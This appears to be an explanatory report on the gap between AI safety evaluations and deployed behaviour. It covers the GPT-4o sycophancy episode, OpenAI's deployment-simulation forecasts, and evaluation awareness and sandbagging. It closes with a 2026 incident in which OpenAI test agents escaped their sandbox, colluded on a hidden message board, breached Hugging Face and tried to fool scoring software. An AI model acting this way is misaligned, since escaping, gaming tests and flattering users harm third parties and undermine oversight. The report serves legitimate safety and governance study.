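# Should a gap between AI safety evaluations and deployed behaviour trigger release restrictions or other governance responses?

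## What the gap is and what responses are proposed

Developers of general-purpose AI models test them before release and use the results to decide whether, and in what form, to release them. The models do not always behave in use as they did in the tests. Researchers call this difference the evaluation gap, and companies, governments and outside experts disagree about how to respond to evidence of one. An update that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 is a small but well-documented case.

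### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Staff ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts without live users, for maths, coding, chat and personality. They also ran safety evaluations, mostly looking for direct harm by a malicious user. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one. The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new model.

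Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long sessions talking with each new model, thought the new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI had favourable test results and launched the model despite a few people's unease. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of its own testers' judgement. OpenAI also called the launch the wrong decision.

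The model praised users extravagantly. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and linked this behaviour to risks around mental health and emotional over-reliance. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and ended an episode of roughly five days.

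The A/B test used real people in real conversations, but realistic conditions do not help much if the testers measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The A/B test then relied on much the same sort of approval to judge the result.

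### The basic terms

A safety evaluation is a test, usually run before release, of what a model can do or how it tends to behave in situations that matter for safety. Deployed behaviour is what the model does in real use by the public or the developer's own staff. Staff use counts because developers often use a model internally before they sell it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

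A model's evaluation gap is the difference between what its evaluations led people to expect and what it does once deployed. The most widely accepted wording for the gap comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that an evaluation gap exists because "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists and needs closing, even among jurisdictions that regulate AI very differently.

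Any safety evaluation relies on an inference from how a model behaved in the test to how it will behave in conditions the test left out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three requirements for that inference to hold. The sample has to be large enough to separate a real difference from noise, the test inputs have to represent the inputs in deployment, and a pass has to reflect a lasting property of the model rather than the model having learned to pass the test.

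### Five sources of the gap

Tests cover too few situations. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and someone usually has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. OpenAI had no sycophancy score in April 2025, so there was no score to look bad. Known failures can get through as well: Bengio and colleagues cite research in which harmful requests got past a model's safety training once researchers put them in the past tense. Rare failures are harder still. As OpenAI notes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that happens once in ten million. (Simple arithmetic gives about a nine in ten chance of missing it altogether.)

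Test prompts also differ from the ones that people write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that developers choose many test prompts because they are difficult or because an earlier model failed on them. Choosing prompts this way is sensible for finding worst cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often something will go wrong among ordinary users.

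Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it matters when the model behaves differently as a result. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, the model labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, but gave only 5.4% of real traffic that label. This shows that the model can tell the two apart, but not that it behaved any better in the tests because of this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that an evaluation remains a fair guide if the task itself makes a model reason about being tested, because the same task would probably have that effect in deployment too. The worry is greater when artificial surroundings reveal the test.

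Evaluators may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do. Scores depend on the wording of the prompt and on how much computing power the model may use before it answers. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results in which one model did substantially better at competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computing time. An evaluator with a small computing budget would have underestimated what the model could do for a well-funded user. It is also hard to prove that a model *cannot* do a dangerous task, since a failed attempt may mean only that nobody found the right prompt. In experiments, researchers have also seen models score below their real ability, which they call sandbagging. This overlaps with evaluation awareness when a model underperforms because it has recognised the test.

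Finally, the system people use may differ from the one evaluators tested. A deployed model comes with a system prompt, memory, tools and filters, which change what it does. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI removed much of the trouble on the Sunday night by editing the system prompt, before it replaced the model. It also found that the memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse. Tools can have a similar effect. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2. They attributed the error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

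A deployed model could in principle also drift after its evaluation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so CodeBot gradually learns to refuse less, and after some months its safety results no longer describe its behaviour. According to the article, this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale. Developers still freeze a model before testing it and change it in separate updates, so retesting at each update can catch the change.

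Different causes of the gap need different responses. Running the same tests for another month may reveal rarer failures, but it will help very little if the model recognises those tests. An outside auditor who examines the model without its memory feature will miss a fault that the feature causes. The failures may still share a pattern. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found that in many of them, developers optimise a score that stands in for a property people care about, and the score then stops reflecting that property. The paper offers this pattern as a way to organise the evidence and does not claim that all the failures have one cause. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o fits the pattern fairly well.

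### When a test overstates the danger

A deployed model can also turn out to be less dangerous than expected. AI systems often do worse in practice than in controlled tests, and Bengio and colleagues mention an AI agent whose code worked but needed a lot of human repair before anyone could use it in a real project. If a test of hacking or laboratory skill has the same weakness, it will overstate what an attacker would gain from the model.

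Safeguards can also make a deployed model less dangerous than an evaluation of its knowledge suggests. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four models a set of chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would therefore have overstated the danger of o1 as deployed, relative to GPT-4o. The study was a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards. They also want developers to keep testing models with the safeguards off, because attackers may get around the safeguards or steal the model. Still, evidence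 of a gap can be a reason to relax a restriction as well as to impose one.

### Possible responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | What happens | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | Evaluators repeat or widen the tests, ideally on the product as people use it | The developer; a government, where the law allows |
| Disclose | The developer publishes the discrepancy and what it knows of the cause | The developer; a legislature, through a transparency law |
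| Report | The developer notifies a public authority | A legislature; a developer can also report by choice |
| Audit | An outside body examines the model, its safeguards or the developer's procedures | The developer, by invitation; a customer, by contract; a government, by law |
| Limit access | The developer restricts the model to certain users or switches off risky features | The developer; a regulator with the legal power |
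| Delay | The developer holds the release until it has better evidence | The developer; a regulator with the legal power |
| Withdraw | The developer takes the model out of service or restores an older one | The developer; a regulator with the legal power |

In practice, most of this is still left to developers. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk management as largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make parts of it a legal duty. Some developers do more than the law requires. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a document describing the model and its testing, reports a pilot that estimated before release how often certain safety-relevant behaviours would occur in traffic like that of OpenAI's users. People can compare a published forecast of this kind with the deployed model's behaviour.

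The table ranks responses by how much they interfere with a release, which differs from ranking them by cost. OpenAI chose the strongest response first with GPT-4o, and could carry it out in days because it ran the model on its own servers and had an older version ready. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, once it has published them for anyone to download, so all useful restrictions on such a model have to come before release.

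Another option is to set a trigger before any gap appears, meaning a defined finding that obliges someone to take a defined action. As a hypothetical example, a developer might commit to limiting access within a week if some harmful behaviour turns out to be ten times as common as forecast. OpenAI had no trigger for sycophancy in April 2025, so the testers' unease did not oblige anyone to act. Afterwards the company said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence.

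### Four positions

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Four positions differ on how to handle this dilemma.

Supporters of conditional release would allow developers to release a frontier model only under stated conditions, such as limits on who can use it, extra monitoring or a deadline for further evidence, and would withdraw it if those conditions were not met. The developer might have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

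Supporters of independent audit want a body outside a developer's control to examine its models, safeguards or procedures. The closest form of this is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

Mandatory incident reporting would require developers to tell a public authority about serious incidents, which each law defines by its own threshold of harm. A broader version would also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

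Others would rely on developers' voluntary commitments, such as published safety frameworks, and on existing tort, contract and criminal law. On this view, a developer that finds a gap should correct its product and answer for any damage under those laws, but should face no new restrictions on release.

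## How well safety evaluations predict deployed behaviour

Most safety evaluations produce a score on a set of prompts, and this score cannot be compared directly with a failure rate among users. To measure an evaluation gap, a developer needs to forecast failures before release and count them afterwards. OpenAI's deployment simulation method does both, and Williams and colleagues published its forecasts for several models alongside the models' behaviour after release.

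### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation takes real conversations with an existing model and lets an unreleased model write the next reply. It has five steps.

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed account details and identifying information. They cut each one off just after a user's message, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
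2. The new model writes a reply to that message, in an environment as close to the real product as OpenAI can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind already on the list, a grader (another model working from written instructions) marks every reply as a failure or not. If 16 replies in 100,000 help someone plan a violent crime, the forecast is 16 per 100,000.
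5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Users have already written the prompts, so evaluators don't have to invent them. A random sample of these prompts also keeps ordinary and strange requests in roughly their real proportions.

OpenAI tried this on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of behaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. The researchers studied the first three models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These later forecasts were the main ones,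 and GPT-5.4 was already in use when they were made, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the researchers could not adjust the forecasts to fit them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the most widely reported result among its key points, saying the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time". The researchers tested predictions of whether each of nine categories of disallowed content would become more or less common across three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. The 92% covers only the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

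A developer cannot know before release which problems will change by a factor of 1.5, so it cannot know which forecasts to hold with 92% confidence. The one miss among the 13 was also in the worse direction. The simulation predicted less disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Part of that correlation probably comes from large differences between categories. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and a rough method could rank those two correctly.

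A tougher test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average on the statistical score that the researchers had chosen in advance. In 11 categories the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of these. The method therefore seems to help when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The simulation did better on average than the difficult prompts, but the researchers had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating the result as confirmatory. The original forecasts of 6 March were not significantly better than either alternative.

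OpenAI tested its own method with its own graders on records that only it holds, so no outsider can repeat the count. Williams and colleagues do report unfavourable results, and they disclose a copying error that had favoured the method until they corrected it. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and developers who reach the models through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The same graders score the simulation and the real conversations, so a failure they overlook will be missing from both, and the forecast will still look accurate.

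Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this test using public data. The researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data.

The worst errors came from differences between the simulated product and the real one. The researchers tested this by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations it had originally taken part in. The users' messages were then the right ones, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors remained. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the forecast for calculator hacking was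 actually off by a factor of 21. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different pipeline from the one behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

Tools are a separate difficulty, because their results depend on files and systems outside the conversation. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and many of those calls change files or contact other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model, asked which of two continuations was real, wrongly chose the simulated one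 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave failure rates similar to the real ones. These results are encouraging, but replaying a model's own sessions is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the new model may take actions that do not appear in the old session.

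### What a clean test leaves open

If evaluators run 10,000 tests that represent real use well and see no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. This is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)^10,000, falls to 5%. For *n* tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a service with ten million conversations a day would have 3,000 failures a day.

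The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out anything up to 3,000 a day. A million clean tests would lower that bound to 30 a day, and 30 million would lower it to one.

Even those figures hold only if the graders catch every failure. If they catch half, the bound doubles. The test conversations must also have the same mix as real ones, which is false for any set of prompts chosen for their difficulty. The calculation also doesn't apply to people who are trying to cause a failure. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse it and post it online, so a failure that is very rare among ordinary users may be easy for an attacker to produce.

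OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour also had a detection limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Allowing for chance, they could look for behaviours more common than about 2.9 per 100,000, and they found none. At ten million conversations a day, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 290 times a day. The evidence that the audit is sensitive enough is also thin, since it consists of showing in hindsight that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

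Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could estimate failure rates below the floor by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. This would not help with failures that only a new feature makes possible, because the feature was not used in old conversations.

### Whether models behave better when they recognise a test

Representative prompts are also harder to recognise as tests. When GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The researchers also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how people were checking its work, which they call metagaming. They found metagaming in 62% of runs on tests for scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims), 76% of runs on tests for cheating at a task, and 0.12% of real conversations.

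Several groups now measure how well models recognise tests, and newer models are better at it. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project of the research group LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions about each transcript and chose the questions that worked best for that model. They scored each model on how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

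Those scores come from models that were asked the question and given a finished transcript to read. A model in the middle of a task may never consider the question. Li and colleagues say that they measured the ability and did not test whether models use it.

They also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to be more like real use than those written by OpenAI's or Google's models. This bias matters for deployment simulation because it persisted when the researchers removed the last few messages and had another model rewrite them, which is close to what OpenAI does. The bias should have little effect on OpenAI's awareness figures, since GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. It might have more effect when a new model continues an older model's conversation.

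Studies conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots. Where researchers could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks that called for a single answer, and in 6% of those where the model acted, saw the result and acted again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models in the comparison also behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

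If the suspicion of being tested caused the caution, simulated tests make robots look safer than they are. But an obviously dangerous task might well prompt both, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Suspicion also does not always lead to safer behaviour. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer, decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

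Experiments that alter a model's reasoning give better evidence of whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several and calls the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that this made little difference to their answers. Schoen and colleagues found that such thoughts did reduce covert actions in models trained not to scheme, so part of that training's apparent benefit may come from the models recognising the test. In a third experiment, researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning tests, so a monitor that reads their reasoning would have found no sign that they recognised one.

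One explanation for the conflict is that noticing a test and acting on it are different abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which the two varied independently. A model could therefore be excellent at spotting tests without changing its behaviour in response.

Developers and evaluators already treat models' awareness of being tested as a serious problem. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its safety argument and says it may be more common than the company believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company found that its models had recognised a test in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict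 on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

This evidence is a reason to give less weight to good results on tests that look artificial, and more weight to tests built from real traffic. Bad results are harder to dismiss, though a model may also behave badly because it has detected that the situation is simulated. The evidence does not give developers a correction they could apply to a score.

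### Single prompts and refusal rates

A test can also measure the wrong thing even when it is realistic and the model doesn't recognise it as a test, as happened in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, is about this kind of mistake. Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

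Anthropic first criticises the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on this measure but fail a person in crisis, who may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives Anthropic's position on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity: "An appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal." The company wants models to help with legitimate questions and hold back the operational details. It therefore recommends that developers count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

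The other target is the single-prompt test. Business Standard retells Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, and it is clear only from the whole conversation that the user is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic has one model play the user and adapt to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

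Older results from Anthropic give an idea of how much the test format matters. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time on single requests involving clear risk, but 86% of the time in tests with longer conversations. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so some of that drop would appear even if they posed no special danger. If a model has an independent 99% chance of handling each message correctly, it has only about a 90% chance of getting through ten messages without a mistake. The model also had to meet more criteria in the longer tests, such as offering resources without being overbearing.

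OpenAI's experience may not count against Anthropic's advice. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of conversation instead of one, which did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But their method already starts from real conversations, often with several earlier messages, and it estimates how often things go wrong across all users. Anthropic is worried about people who lead a model step by step towards an answer that it would refuse if asked outright. There may be too few of these people to noticeably change an average, even if they do most of the harm.

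Neither set of Anthropic's figures comes from real use, so they show that the two formats give different results, but not which better predicts deployed behaviour. The automated grading adds further uncertainty. Anthropic notes that AI judges tend to score longer answers higher, and may pass a reply containing harmful information because it also includes a warning.

Refusal measures are still widely used, partly because they are cheap to run and easy to compare. On 1 December, *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index that scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Scoring both corrects a fault of refusal-only measures, which reward a model that refuses everything. One part of the index also tests whether models still refuse under common methods of attack. A buyer could reasonably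 use the index to compare models, but it does not estimate how often any of them will cause harm.

### Whether the public can tell which model was tested

Even a very good test describes only the system tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines whether the public can tell if they are using the tested system. It covers the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them.

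To connect a published evaluation to a live service, an outsider would need to know exactly which version the developer tested, which version the service now runs, and which changes lead the provider to test again or narrow its earlier claims. None of the 13 providers published all of this. *Silent Updates* (2026), a related paper on nine companies that serve their own models, gives Anthropic partial credit for naming the fixed version it had evaluated, but an outsider still could not confirm that the service ran that version.

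The ICML researchers also ran four small probes of live systems:

- One looked at replies that steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss.
- Another compared different endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) that all offered DeepSeek V3, and found differences between them.
- A third found differences between languages within a single deployment.
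- The last repeated its queries for 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness, to see whether behaviour changed over time.

Together the probes showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the host, the language and the date, but they could not show why. A difference between two hosts of DeepSeek V3, for example, might come from a filter, a system prompt, a compressed copy of the model or an update, and the public documents do not show which.

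The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. The researchers found that outsiders could not tell if a provider tested one model and served another, but they did not find a provider doing so. Providers may well keep better records privately. Still, the missing link between tested and served models weakens any outside measurement of the evaluation gap, because if a model misbehaves in use, an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluation was wrong or described a different system.

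### Whether passing tests can certify a model

In another ICML paper, *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, Liu examines what behavioural tests could establish even if evaluators ran them perfectly. The evaluator in Liu's analysis sees only what an AI agent does in tests and wants to certify that the agent's risk in deployment is below some limit.

Some situations may arise in deployment that can never arise in tests. Suppose, for example, that every test uses fake bank accounts. One agent is safe everywhere, while another behaves identically in every situation the tests can reach but steals money when it encounters a real account. Both produce the same test records, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart, however many tests the evaluator runs.

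If tests can reach the dangerous situation but seldom do, the evaluator needs to run many of them. When each test has probability ε of reaching it, the number needed for a fixed chance of catching the bad agent grows in proportion to 1/ε, as in the rule of three. Deliberately hunting for failures is valuable because it can raise ε. A situation that comes up once in ten million real conversations might come up once in a thousand attempts by a skilled tester, and a few thousand attempts would then probably find it.

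Liu concludes that test results become a certificate only with a "bridge assumption", a further reason to think that behaviour in the tests carries over to deployment. Evaluators could supply this by widening the tests until they cover the situations that matter. Developers could restrict the system so that it cannot enter untested situations, for instance by giving the agent no access to real accounts. Or they could use another kind of trustworthy evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

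The logic is sound, since a test cannot show what happens in situations that the test leaves out. Its practical importance depends on the premise that an agent might behave in any way at all in untested situations, and trained models are usually more regular than that. OpenAI's forecasts are some evidence of this regularity, since behaviour in one model's old conversations roughly carried over to the next model's real ones.

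The premise is plausible, though. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, in an experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes. They exposed the difference by adjusting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Such a model can therefore exist, and evidence from inside a model can sometimes reveal one. But the researchers had to build theirs on purpose, and Liu's argument includes no estimate of how often ordinary training produces one.

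Liu accepts that behavioural tests are useful for finding faults and for estimating risk in situations like those tested. Many release decisions need only such an estimate. But Liu argues that passing a test does not show that a model is safe in deployment unless someone states the assumptions that connect the two, which limits what auditors can certify from tests alone. Deployment simulation assumes that next month's conversations will resemble last month's, that the simulated product behaves like the real one, and that the graders work. OpenAI can check the first two assumptions after each release, and it found that the second did not fully hold for GPT-5.4.

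### Which behaviours developers can now forecast

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best available evidence on where prediction works. The table shows selected results from Williams and colleagues, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
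| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The third row shows the method's clearest success. False claims about tools became three times as common in GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Across all 20 categories, 15 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. Assuming that rates had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been that accurate in 13 categories.

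In the five categories where the forecast was off by more than a factor of two, it always underestimated the rate of failures in deployment. One of the five was emotional reliance, which OpenAI had worried about since the GPT-4o episode. The simulation suggested a slight improvement, but the real rate more than doubled. Five misses from one model are too few to prove a lasting bias, but anyone who bases a trigger on such forecasts would be wise to allow for underestimates.

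Rates also change after release. The researchers often saw larger swings from week to week within a single deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A forecast can therefore become inaccurate within months, even without a new model.

Developers can now forecast fairly well how often a chat model will produce familiar, reasonably common failures among ordinary users, provided the product and its users stay much the same. They have much less evidence for forecasting failures rarer than a few per million, failures caused by patient attempts to get round safeguards, and failures involving features that no earlier model had.

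Agents are the largest area where evaluations are weak, and companies are giving them more to do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said it was very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a model to a full system to several agents working together adds more sources of variation, which she called "a mess."

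## Harmful behaviour that occurred before release

A rule that applies only at public release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. Several of the most serious AI failures of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their models. In the worst known case, most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release rule might never have applied to it.

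### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It was testing two models, the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, carrying out its task step by step with software tools. OpenAI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and relied instead on a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet.

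The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first sign to 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were leaving notes in that service asking for missing files, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

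On 27 June a security tool flagged an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the alert to agents using the message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded the package service, and staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board was or why it mattered.

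The next day agents built a new message board, and by 9 July they had used another previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material about the test. They found publicly visible login credentials, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

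Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run entirely by autonomous agents, using a model that the company could not yet identify. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but switched to an open-weight model because the commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work.

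OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, the two companies compared their information and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It might have taken longer to reach that conclusion without the attack on its own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

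### What the independent investigation found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on its premises and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

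Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained those answers (according to Platformer, it did not), so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring software.

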